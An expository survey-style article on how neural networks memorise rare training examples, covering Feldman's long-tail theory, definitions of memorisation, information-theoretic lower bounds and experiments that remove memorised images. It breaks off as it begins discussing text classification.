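# Memorisation of rare examples in natural data and in clean synthetic tasks

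## What memorising an example means, and what a long tail is

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Networks memorise some of these examples, meaning that they get them right because they were in the collection and would probably get them wrong otherwise. Researchers study this in natural data, such as photographs or text from the web, where many of the memorised examples are rare cases. They also study it in small artificial tasks, where they know everything about the data and can watch memorised answers appear and, often, disappear again.

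A network might be trained to sort photographs of animals into classes such as birds, mammals and reptiles. Its training set has thousands of pictures of sparrows and gulls but only one of a kiwi, taken at night in undergrowth, and the kiwi looks more like a hedgehog than like any of the other birds. If the network does not fit that picture, it will probably get other night-time kiwis wrong too, because no other training picture links such an image to the word "bird". By contrast, a network trained on a table of sums of two numbers below 100 no longer needs any stored entries once it can compute addition. Before then, storing entries gives it correct answers only for the sums in the table.

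### Fitting the training set

A network learns from the examples in its training set. Its test error is the share of mistakes it makes on new examples from the same source, and its generalisation gap is its test error minus its training error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image networks on CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. One network labelled every training picture correctly and 85.75% of the test pictures, so its generalisation gap was 14.25 percentage points. Fitting every training label is called interpolation. The network was also overparameterised, meaning that it had more parameters (about 1.65 million) than training examples (50,000).

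Zhang and colleagues also replaced the true labels with random ones. Standard networks still fitted all of CIFAR10's training pictures and 95.20% of a million pictures from the larger ImageNet collection, but they did no better than chance on CIFAR10's test pictures. This ruled out the idea that such networks do well on new data because they cannot memorise. Theorists still argue over what does explain it, as in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026).

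### Four senses of memorisation

"Memorise" has no agreed meaning in this literature. In *Memorization in deep learning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) list seven main definitions and note that many authors use the word simply to mean learning or fitting. Four senses matter when comparing natural data with artificial tasks.

**Label memorisation** is the rise in the chance of predicting an example's label correctly when the training set includes that example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines it for a training algorithm A, a training set S and the example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

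mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Suppose 95 of 100 networks trained with the kiwi picture label it "bird", and 20 of 100 trained without it do. The picture's label memorisation is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when this value exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. An ordinary sparrow scores close to zero because the network can learn to label it from the other sparrows. Any sum in the table also scores close to zero once the network can add.

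Feldman shows that average label memorisation equals the generalisation gap, in expectation over training sets. This is because the left-hand probability in the formula, averaged over all examples, is the training accuracy, and the right-hand one is the accuracy on examples the network has never seen, which test accuracy estimates. The CIFAR10 network above would have an average of roughly 0.14 on the true labels. With random labels, the same architecture got 9.78% of the test pictures right, so the average would be about 0.90. An average of 0.14 could come from every picture scoring about 0.14, or from one picture in seven scoring close to 1. The gap alone does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot test the claim that memorisation is concentrated on rare examples.

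**Counterfactual memorisation** applies the same subtraction to text, where there is no single label to get right. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) measure the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document that a language model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. They then subtract the average for models trained without the document from the average for models trained with it. Training a pair of models for every document would take far too much computation, so they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the collection, and used them for all documents. An announcement by the American Jewish Congress, printed entirely in capitals, scored 0.65. A stock-options notice with many near-copies, differing mainly in company, date and price, scored 0.036, because removing one copy leaves the others. The most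 difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

Each of these models went through its data 60 times, whereas large language models usually make far fewer passes. The number of times a text occurs in the training set can therefore differ from its number of exposures, which is how many times the model is trained on it. The announcement could occur once in the set and still have 60 exposures.

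A language model shows **verbatim memorisation** of a training passage when it is given the opening and reproduces the rest exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard test. Suppose the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789" when it always takes the likeliest next token (greedy decoding), the number is extractable with four words of context. In the paper's experiments, the model had to produce 50 tokens exactly. The test is popular largely because it requires no retraining, but the result depends on the prompt. On a sample weighted towards duplicated passages, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of the passages from a model with 6 billion parameters when the opening was 50 tokens long, and 65% when it was 450. The result also depends on any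 text placed before the opening. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) distinguishes passages that the model reproduces whatever precedes them from borderline ones that it reproduces only in some contexts.

**Unintended memorisation** is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what knowledge of the general distribution supplies. The term comes from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which used it more narrowly for the memorisation of data irrelevant to the task, such as someone's social security number. The broader sense comes from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which measures unintended memorisation in bits. In its example, a training text gives the 31-digit value of 2¹⁰⁰. A model that can multiply can produce those digits without remembering the text, so they do not count towards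 its unintended memorisation.

### When reproduction and memorisation come apart

A language model can reproduce a passage word for word without having memorised it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, deleted the passages it completed exactly from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. Their strictest filter removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of those passages. The new model still completed about 1% of them, including sequences that count upwards in Roman numerals, which can be continued by following the pattern. When the team deleted only exact copies, the new model completed up to 40%, but this is weaker evidence because they found near-duplicates still in the data for every such passage they looked up.

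Researchers have not settled how much apparent verbatim memorisation is really predictability. Carlini and colleagues gave their test passages to GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection, and it completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a similar-sized model trained on the passages. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, attribute a much larger share to predictability. They compare the probability of a continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. For example, "John Doe" may be likely after "The murder was committed by" simply because it is a common placeholder name. By this criterion, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test would count as memorised by the largest OPT and Llama models in their study are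 merely common. The GPT-2 comparison is cruder but easier to interpret, since the 55% to 90% range depends on the threshold chosen, and they checked the criterion against actual retraining on only 50 pieces of natural text, with a correlation of 0.71.

A network can also memorise an example that an extraction test misses. Carlini and colleagues inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a small corpus of financial news, trained a network on it, and then used the network to score all one billion possible numbers. The inserted number ranked first, about 15 times more likely than the next. But the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding from those words would never produce the number, and the standard extraction test with that opening would have missed it. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares the likelihoods of planted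 codes as well as looking for them in generated text.

### The long tail

A natural category such as "bird" is a mixture of many species, each photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. Feldman models such a class as a set of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that a learner tends to get right or wrong together. For example, a network that correctly classifies one picture of a kiwi at night will tend to classify the next one correctly too. A singleton is an example that occurs exactly once in the training set, or the only member of its subpopulation there, such as the only night-time kiwi.

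The long tail of a distribution consists of the many rare kinds of case that together make up a sizeable share of its probability. The usual mathematical model is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i, so the tenth kind is a tenth as frequent as the first. With 50,000 kinds, the most common has a probability of nearly 9%. In a training set of 50,000 examples, a kind at about rank 4,400 would appear once on average. More than 45,000 kinds are rarer than that, and together they make up about a fifth of the probability. Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples in such a training set, or some 8,500, are singletons. He also proves that, under such a distribution, failing to fit the singletons raises a learner's test error.

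Most of the evidence that natural data look like this comes from collections with unusually detailed annotation. In the SUN collection of scenes, the number of examples per object class has a long tail, and so do the patterns of which parts of a bus or a person are visible. This supports the claim but does not quite establish it, because subpopulations in Feldman's sense depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. They need not match any category that an annotator would recognise, so nobody can simply count them.

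### Clean synthetic tasks

In a clean synthetic task, such as the table of sums, a known procedure generates the data. The experimenter sets the rule, the noise, and how often each case occurs, all of which are unknown in natural data.

The rule for the table is addition, but nobody can write down the rule that makes a photograph show a bird. The experimenter can also put wrong answers into 5% of the table and keep a list of them. A network that reproduces one of these wrong answers must have memorised the entry, since the rule gives a different answer. A strange label on the kiwi picture might be a mistake, or it might be the only evidence of a real kind of bird. The experimenter can also control frequency, by including every pair of numbers once or by making some pairs a thousand times more common than others. Nobody can tell from one photograph of a kiwi whether such pictures make up one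 in 50,000 of all the images the network will see or one in 50 million, and memorising it is far more useful in the first case.

A clean task may even have no rule to learn. Morris and colleagues train models on strings of tokens drawn uniformly at random. These strings contain no pattern to generalise, so any information a model stores about them is unintended memorisation.

### Features, superposition and double descent

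A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, the list of numbers that its internal units produce for a given input. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that partly overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, found that small networks do this when each feature is rarely active, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere. They used synthetic data because the true features of natural data are unknown. A data-point feature is a direction that represents one training example rather than a property shared by many. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, report such directions in the same kind of toy model when the training set is small.

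Capacity is the largest amount of information about its training data that a model can store, measured in bits or bits per parameter. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as the model or the dataset grows. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) described this curve for growing models, with its peak near the point where the model first becomes able to interpolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual explanation. At the peak, the model has only just enough freedom to fit the sample, so noise in the data can make its predictions very inaccurate, while a much larger model can fit the same sample more smoothly. Theorists can derive the curve exactly for simple models such as linear regression, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that a complete account is still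 missing.

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training set. In the table of sums, a network that groks would get every training entry right for thousands of steps while still failing on the sums left out. It would then start to get those right too, with no change in the data.

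## Why a learner may have to memorise examples it sees once

Feldman begins with a simple classification problem. It has N possible inputs, called points, and no point resembles any other. A point can stand for a whole subpopulation, such as photographs of kiwis at night, as if they were all identical. Each point has one correct label out of m possible labels, and a frequency, which is the probability that the next example will be that point.

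Two random draws create each instance of the problem. The first sets the frequencies: Feldman takes a list of possible frequencies, called the prior, gives every point a value picked at random from the list, and rescales the values so that they add up to 1. The second sets the labels by drawing a function that assigns a label to every point from a known distribution. Every label is known in advance if that distribution puts all its weight on one function, while one point's label gives no information about another's if the distribution is uniform over all functions. The learner then receives n labelled examples and produces a classifier, without access to the frequencies of the points.

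### What a misclassified singleton costs

Suppose that a point appears exactly once in the training set. The probability of this is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ for a point of frequency α, because the point has to come up in one draw and stay away in the other n − 1. Weighting every possible frequency by this probability gives the expected frequency of a point that the learner has seen once, which Feldman calls τ₁:

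τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here E is the average over the frequencies that a point can have. Points that appear twice have an expected frequency τ₂, with one more factor of α and one fewer of (1 − α) in both averages, and so on for τ₃ and the rest. Feldman's main result, Theorem 2.3, is that every learning algorithm satisfies

test error ≥ lowest achievable test error + τ₁ × (singletons it misclassifies) + τ₂ × (points seen twice that it misclassifies) + …

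The inequality holds for each training set separately, with the test error averaged over all the instances that could have produced that set. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best algorithm given the same data. It can be far above zero, because no algorithm can do much better than guess on unpredictable points that are missing from the training set.

A classifier's test error is the total frequency of the points it gets wrong. These frequencies are unknown, so the expected error is the sum of their expected values given the training set. Feldman draws labels and frequencies independently, so each singleton has expected frequency τ₁ whatever its label, and misclassifying it adds τ₁ to the expected error. The learner can avoid this error by repeating the label from the training set, which is always correct in the basic model. For a point outside the training set, it can only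 choose the most likely label given the data. An algorithm that does both is optimal, and it does not need the prior on frequencies.

### Why outliers have to be memorised too

A learner would ideally memorise only the singletons that are likely to come up again, but Feldman gives an example in which nothing in the data distinguishes them. The training set has n = 50,000 examples, drawn from two groups of points that each have half the total probability. The first group has 25,000 points with a frequency of one in 50,000, and the second has 1.25 billion points with a frequency of one in 2.5 billion. About 9,200 points from the first group will appear exactly once in the training set. The second group supplies about 25,000 examples, nearly all of them singletons. Only the first group's singletons, about 27% of the total, are therefore worth memorising. A singleton's expected frequency, τ₁,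 is about 0.27/n.

A learner that knew the true frequencies could ignore the whole second group and add at most 1/n to its test error. But a learner that knows only the prior has to memorise the outliers, or it would miss the useful rare cases among them. Feldman calculates that if such a learner fits just half of its training set, its error is more than 13 percentage points above the lowest achievable error.

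Many standard generalisation bounds imply that a learner should not memorise singletons, the examples it sees only once. A bound that uses no information about frequencies must hold even when every singleton is an outlier and fitting singletons has no benefit. Feldman argues that such bounds cannot guide the choice of how much to memorise.

### Zipf and uniform frequencies

In the Zipf example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are singletons, so a learner that misclassified all of them would add 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points, to its test error. With ten equally likely classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets a tenth of them right, so its error rises by about 7 points, when the lowest achievable error is about 15%. With two classes, it gets half of them right and its error rises by about 4 points, when the lowest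 achievable error is 8.5%.

If all N points are equally frequent, τ₁ is exactly 1/N, because the learner already knows each point's frequency and seeing the point doesn't change it. When N = n, about 37% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner gets wrong adds 1/n to its expected error, so guessing on them raises the error a lot. When N = 100n, about 99% of the examples are singletons, but each mistake adds only a hundredth as much. The table compares these cases for ten classes, with labels that the learner cannot predict. The Zipf figures are Feldman's, and the others follow from τ₁ = 1/N.

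| Frequencies | τ₁ | Singletons in training set | Cost of guessing on them | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf, N = n | 0.47/n | 17% | 7 points | 15% |
| Uniform, N = n | 1/n | 37% | 33 points | 33% |
| Uniform, N = 100n | 0.01/n | 99% | 0.9 points | 89% |

In the last row, nearly everything in the training set is a singleton, but memorising the singletons hardly helps because the learner will almost never meet the same points again. The benefit of memorising singletons depends on how much probability lies in points with a frequency near 1/n, because much more frequent points usually appear several times and much rarer ones seldom return. Feldman proves a version of this in both directions. τ₁ is at least 1/(5n) times the share of probability in points with frequencies between 1/(3n) and 2/n. Conversely, if no point has a frequency between 1/(2n²) and a small multiple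 of (log n)/n, a learner can ignore every singleton and lose at most about 1/n in total. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) applies the same model of frequencies to diffusion models, which generate images, and also finds that failing to memorise does little harm when the frequencies have no heavy tail.

More data does not necessarily remove the need to memorise. As n grows, 1/n falls, and kinds that were too rare to be worth memorising become worth it. A Zipf distribution has substantial probability at every scale down to its rarest kind, so ignoring examples seen once adds error until there are many more examples than kinds.

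### When fitting requires memorising

Theorem 2.3 is about fitting the training examples, which does not always require memorising them. A network can fit the kiwi picture only by memorising most of it, but a network that can add can fit the whole table of sums without memorising any entry, even if each sum has a frequency near 1/n. The argument for memorising singletons therefore holds only if enough of the probability falls on examples with frequencies near 1/n and the learner cannot predict the singletons' labels from the other examples.

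Feldman gives two reasons why the second condition might hold. There may be so many plausible labellings that the other examples do not determine the right one, or there may be a simple rule that no feasible algorithm can find. For example, some cryptographic functions use a short secret key to generate labels that look random to any efficient algorithm. In practice, a network that has fitted the table of sums but has not yet grokked has also failed to find a simple rule, though only temporarily.

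He also calculates the cost of restricting memorisation, as a designer might do through regularisation (penalising complex models) or by compressing the model. Suppose that no example's label memorisation can exceed 0.5, that there are ten classes with unpredictable labels, and that the kinds follow a Zipf distribution:

| Kinds | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added cost of the limit |
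|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If a dataset combines two groups of people, one with 50,000 examples and one with 10,000, the same limit reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Differential privacy has a similar effect. It limits the factor by which changing one training example can change the probability of any outcome. In the ten-class case, limiting this factor to 6 for changes to a single label reduces accuracy as much as the limit of 0.5 does.

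### Wrong labels

Some labels in real datasets are wrong. In Theorem 2.4, Feldman multiplies the cost of misclassifying a singleton by a confidence margin. This is the probability that the observed label is correct minus the probability of the likeliest alternative, given all the data, or zero if the difference is negative. (His printed formula takes the minimum of zero and the difference, which could never be positive. The argument needs the maximum.)

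For example, suppose someone replaces 20% of the labels in the ten-class Zipf problem with random labels. The margin for a singleton is then 0.8, and guessing on singletons lowers accuracy by a little under 6 points instead of 7. The learner should still memorise every singleton's label, including the wrong ones, because each is more likely to be right than any other label. It should not memorise the label of a sparrow marked "reptile" when hundreds of other sparrows are labelled correctly. With noisy labels, the best learner may therefore memorise its singletons without interpolating the training data.

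Feldman assumes that labelling mistakes are few and mainly affect atypical examples. His argument can still hold when the mistakes fall on the examples where memorisation matters. If 2% of all the labels in the Zipf example were wrong and every mistake fell on a singleton, about 12% of the singletons would have wrong labels, but the average margin would still be about 0.87. The argument fails only when the labels of rare cases are so unreliable that the observed label is no longer the best guess.

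### Data that never repeat exactly

In a real image collection, the chance of seeing the same picture again is practically zero, so fitting a training picture has no value in itself. Feldman points out that changing any algorithm's predictions on exactly the training pictures would have practically no effect on test error. Memorising the kiwi picture helps only if it also changes the network's predictions for other night-time kiwis.

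He calls this effect coupling. For a subpopulation with ℓ members in the training set, he compares the algorithm's predictions on one of them with its predictions on a random new member. If the probabilities of any outcome differ by at most 1 − λ_ℓ, the algorithm has coupling of at least λ_ℓ. Theorem 2.3 then holds with subpopulations in place of points and each loss multiplied by the corresponding λ. If λ₁ were 0.5 in the ten-class Zipf example, the guaranteed loss from guessing on singletons would fall from about 7 points to 3.5.

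A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It has coupling 1 if the members of every subpopulation are closer to each other than to anything else. Feldman also proves strong coupling for linear classifiers that separate the classes by nearly the widest possible margin, provided that different subpopulations point in almost unrelated directions. In his example, it is enough for the number of dimensions to grow roughly as n², where n is the number of training examples. For 50,000 examples that would be billions of dimensions, far more than the last layer of an ordinary network has. The proof therefore does not directly cover deep networks, though the condition may be much stronger than necessary.

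He argues by analogy that deep networks probably show some coupling, because their last layers behave partly like nearest-neighbour rules and partly like linear classifiers. His later experiments with Chiyuan Zhang investigate how much coupling they show by removing training images and looking for related test images that the network then gets wrong.

### Assumptions that could fail

In the proof, every singleton has the same expected frequency because labels and frequencies are independent and the points have no structure. In natural data, a learner can sometimes tell from an input or its label that an example is an outlier. A blank photograph or a string of random characters is unlikely to be the first member of a useful subpopulation, and a learner that recognises such examples can ignore them with little loss of accuracy. So the claim that outliers have to be memorised applies best to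 outliers that look like ordinary rare cases.

Relations between subpopulations can lower or raise the benefit of memorising a singleton. Theorem 2.3 allows for them, since the distribution of labellings can make similar subpopulations likely to share a label. The figures of 7 and 4 points, however, assume that a learner that hasn't seen a singleton can only guess its label. If pictures of other flightless birds make "bird" a likely label for the kiwi, less memorisation is needed. But a singleton may be worth more than τ₁ if it also helps with cases outside its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives examples in which a learner can combine rare features that it has seen separately.

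Feldman's model also puts no limit on how many labels the optimal algorithm can store. A learner with limited capacity has to choose. In the Zipf example, the formulas give τ₂ as about 1.1/n and τ₃ as about 2/n, so such a learner should generally store points it has seen two or three times before it stores singletons. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related competition, in which general rules, arbitrary facts and details of which examples appeared in training all draw on one budget of information. Under such a budget, a learner may do better to leave out a singleton even when storing it would have some value.

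### Harmless interpolation

Another view is that networks memorise because it does no harm, whether or not it helps. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) studies linear models with many more features than examples. Such a model can fit every noisy training value exactly and still recover the true signal, because it spreads the adjustment for each noisy value over so many features that its other predictions hardly change.

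In terms of coupling, fitting a noisy value has almost no effect beyond the example itself, so a model can fit noise safely but gains nothing from doing so. Feldman replies that, in the problems where researchers have shown interpolation to be harmless, algorithms that do not interpolate do as well or better. The results on harmless interpolation therefore do not explain why the most accurate classifiers on many image datasets interpolate. When *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) reviewed these results, they were also limited in scope, because the strongest guarantees required statistically independent features or simple transformations of them.

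Preventing a network from memorising its singletons should lower test accuracy, mainly on rare cases, if Feldman is right, but leave it unchanged if interpolation is merely harmless.

Cheng and Barber (2026), in *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, show that fitting the training data closely can be necessary or harmful in the same model, depending on the noise. They study linear regression with at least as many coefficients as examples. The coefficients come from a known prior, and each observed value includes noise of variance σ². A method that does not overfit has a mean squared training error of about σ², while one that interpolates has a training error of zero. Cheng and Barber use "memorisation" to mean a training error far below σ², which describes the fit as a whole and not the effect of any single example.

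They prove that the training error of the best possible predictor lies between two limits:

σ⁴/(V + σ²) ≤ training error ≤ σ⁴/(1/J + σ²)

V is the variance of the noise-free values under the prior. J, the prior's Fisher information, measures how sharply the prior concentrates those values. If the values follow a normal distribution, V = 1/J and the two limits are equal. With V = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the best predictor has a training error of about 0.009, less than a tenth of the noise variance, and any method with a much larger training error predicts less well. With V = 1 and σ² = 10, the best predictor's training error is about 9.1, and a method with a much smaller one predicts less well.

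More generally, close fitting is necessary when σ² is below 1/J and harmful when σ² is above V, with no equally simple answer in between. If the prior strongly favours a simple structure, such as one where only a few coefficients differ much from zero, 1/J is small and close fitting is necessary only when noise is very low. This fits Feldman's conditions well. Memorising helps when the data are reliable and the cases have little in common, and it helps much less when a simple rule connects them.

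### Memorising whole examples

Storing one of ten labels takes only about 3.3 bits. A language model that reproduces a passage has stored far more than a label, so Feldman's theorem does not explain that reproduction. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) construct tasks in which an accurate learner has to retain nearly whole examples, including details irrelevant to the task. They measure how much a model reveals about its training set to someone who already knows the true distribution. This measure is close to unintended memorisation in the broad sense.

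In one task, each example is a string of d bits and the learner has to say which cluster it belongs to. Each cluster fixes the values of a small random set of positions, and its members have random bits everywhere else. Two members of a cluster match at all the fixed positions and at about half of the others, so they resemble each other slightly more than chance would predict. A learner that has seen one member can use this resemblance to recognise another. With 1,000 clusters and strings of 10,000 bits, a few hundred fixed positions are enough for the learner to identify the right cluster. But it cannot tell from one member which positions are fixed, so it has to keep information about the whole string, although most of it is irrelevant.

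Brown and colleagues prove that, when there are as many clusters as training examples, any learner whose error is close to the lowest achievable must hold an amount of information proportional to nd, the size of the training set. This holds whatever algorithm the learner uses and however it represents what it has learned.

Their other task is an abstract version of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own random reference string. An example consists of the subpopulation's name and a slightly corrupted opening of the string, of random length, and the learner has to predict the next bit. A later question can concern any position, so the learner needs to keep every bit it has seen, including the corrupted ones. For this task, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner approaching the lowest achievable error has to encode almost all the information in its singletons. They conjecture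 the same for the cluster task.

These results concern information and do not guarantee that anyone could extract the examples in practice. Brown and colleagues therefore trained logistic regression models and neural networks on synthetic data from the cluster task, and attacked them using only the models' outputs. For instance, the attack searched for the input to which a model assigned the highest probability for a chosen cluster. On average, it recovered more than 97% of the singletons' bits.

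The proofs use artificial tasks in which the subpopulations are assumed to be independent. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language or images, although they expect weaker results to hold without it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. The need to memorise also depends on examples being scarce. With N equally likely subpopulations and somewhat more than N log N examples, there will almost certainly be no singletons, and a far smaller model can perform the same task.

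Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how quickly the memorisation requirement falls as a learner sees more members of a cluster. The learner has to distinguish members of the cluster from background examples. A new member is only weakly correlated with the members in the training set, so whatever the model retains about the training members contains at most a small fraction ρ as much information about the new one. Classifying the new member with reasonable accuracy requires some fixed amount of information about it, so the model has to retain an amount proportional to 1/ρ about the training examples. Feldman and colleagues then subtract the part of this information that describes the cluster in general.

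For clusters that follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, they find that a learner with k examples of a cluster has to memorise on the order of d/k bits about those examples. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum when k is at most about √d. The memorisation requirement falls much faster with k in the bit-string task of Brown and colleagues, roughly as d/4ᵏ, because each further example helps the learner identify which positions are fixed.

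The results also extend to long-tailed mixtures of clusters, where a cluster with two or three examples still adds to the total, though less than a singleton does. The reduction from d to d/k requires k different examples, because training on the same example k times gives the learner no new information about which of its details belong to the cluster. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026), which reviews this line of work, notes that later researchers have warned against interpreting the necessity of memorisation too broadly.

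## Tests of whether memorising rare examples improves accuracy

Feldman's theorem alone cannot show that networks trained on photographs benefit from memorising, because nobody can count the subpopulations in a real image collection. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reported the first direct test. If the theory is right, removing memorised images from the training set should lower test accuracy, and the correct classification of many test images should each depend on a single memorised training image. Feldman and Zhang looked for both effects in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes).

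### Estimating memorisation with a few thousand networks

Measuring label memorisation directly would take a separate set of training runs for every image. Networks trained on the same data differ by chance, so estimating one image's score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 runs. Covering all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 would take about 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. For any given training image, about 2,800 networks were trained with it and about 1,200 without it. The image's estimated memorisation is the share of the 2,800 that label it correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do. Its estimated influence on a test image is the same difference, but in how often the two groups label the test image correctly. The same 4,000 networks can be used for every training image because each random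 subset leaves out a different 30%. Feldman and Zhang also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet.

The estimate differs slightly from label memorisation, because the networks that lack an image also lack 30% of the others. Suppose a training set has two pictures of kiwis at night, and either one is enough for a network to label the other. Removing one from the full set doesn't change how networks label it, so each has a label memorisation of zero. But 30% of the networks that lack one picture also lack the other, so the estimate for each is about 0.3. A cut-off of 0.25 or 0.3 can therefore include some images that are not singletons.

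The method picked out rare examples in a task where the experimenters controlled how often each digit occurred. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* used 100 models to apply it to a network that adds handwritten digits. The ten most memorised examples containing the rare digit 9 each occurred exactly once.

### Removing memorised images

About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or some 410,000, had estimated memorisation of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6. The most memorised images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

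The gap of 0.8 points shows only that memorised images contribute somewhat more to accuracy than average ones. The full drop of 3.4 points matters more for the theory, because removing the memorised images would not have lowered accuracy, and might have raised it, if they had all been mistakes and useless oddities.

But removing an image also removes whatever it contributes to common patterns, and a network might be able to learn from an image without fitting its label. The experiment therefore shows that the memorised images are useful, but does not establish that the network needs to memorise them to benefit. Most of them also seem to have little effect individually, since a loss of 3.4 points is about 1,700 of the 50,000 test images, or one test image for every 240 training images removed.

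### Matching training images to test images

To find more specific evidence, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. They kept pairs in which the training image had an estimated memorisation of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of labelling the test image correctly by at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
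| Different test images in them | 33 (0.33%) | 888 (8.88%) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

On ImageNet, nearly nine in ten of these test images had only one influential training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations that appear only once in the training data. The effect on MNIST was very weak. This also fits the theory, since handwritten digits vary much less than photographs and each digit has thousands of training examples.

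They then retrained networks on CIFAR-100 without the training images from these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Over 100 runs, average test accuracy fell by 2.54 points, from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of those points. This is much stronger evidence than the bulk removal on ImageNet, because almost all of the loss was on the images where the theory predicts it. The result also shows that deep networks have some of the coupling that Feldman's argument depends on, because fitting one image changed the predictions for similar ones.

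Some of the benefit comes from flaws in how the datasets were collected. Pairs of training and test images with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar things without coming from the same series.

The number of pairs depends on the thresholds. When Feldman and Zhang repeated the selection on CIFAR-100 with two separate sets of 2,000 networks, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs from each set of networks also appeared in the other. With 2,000 networks, the standard error of an influence estimate is at most about 0.025, so chance alone should produce almost no pairs above 0.15. The estimates for pairs just over the threshold will still tend to be too high. The threshold also excludes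 every training image that raises a test image's chance of being classified correctly by only 5 or 10 percentage points, and there could be a great many of those.

For the same reason, the 2.92% of ImageNet test images in the pairs does not measure how much accuracy memorisation adds. If accuracy on those images fell by 27 points without their partners, as on CIFAR-100, the pairs would account for a little under one point of ImageNet accuracy. Weaker influences would add to this, but the experiment does not measure by how much.

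### Why retraining the last layer misses memorisation

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the full training set, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

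The shortcut fails because the earlier layers were already trained on every image. They give the unusual kiwi picture a representation close to those of other birds, so a new last layer can label it correctly without being trained on it. Most of the memorisation must therefore happen before the last layer. The retrained last layers produced 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but in most pairs the images did not look alike.

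### Text classification

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on text. Their datasets were film-review sentences labelled positive or negative (SST-2), pairs of sentences where the first may or may not imply the second (SNLI), and questions and answers sorted by topic (Yahoo! Answers). They used influence functions instead of training thousands of models. These functions estimate from one trained model how its confidence in an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training.

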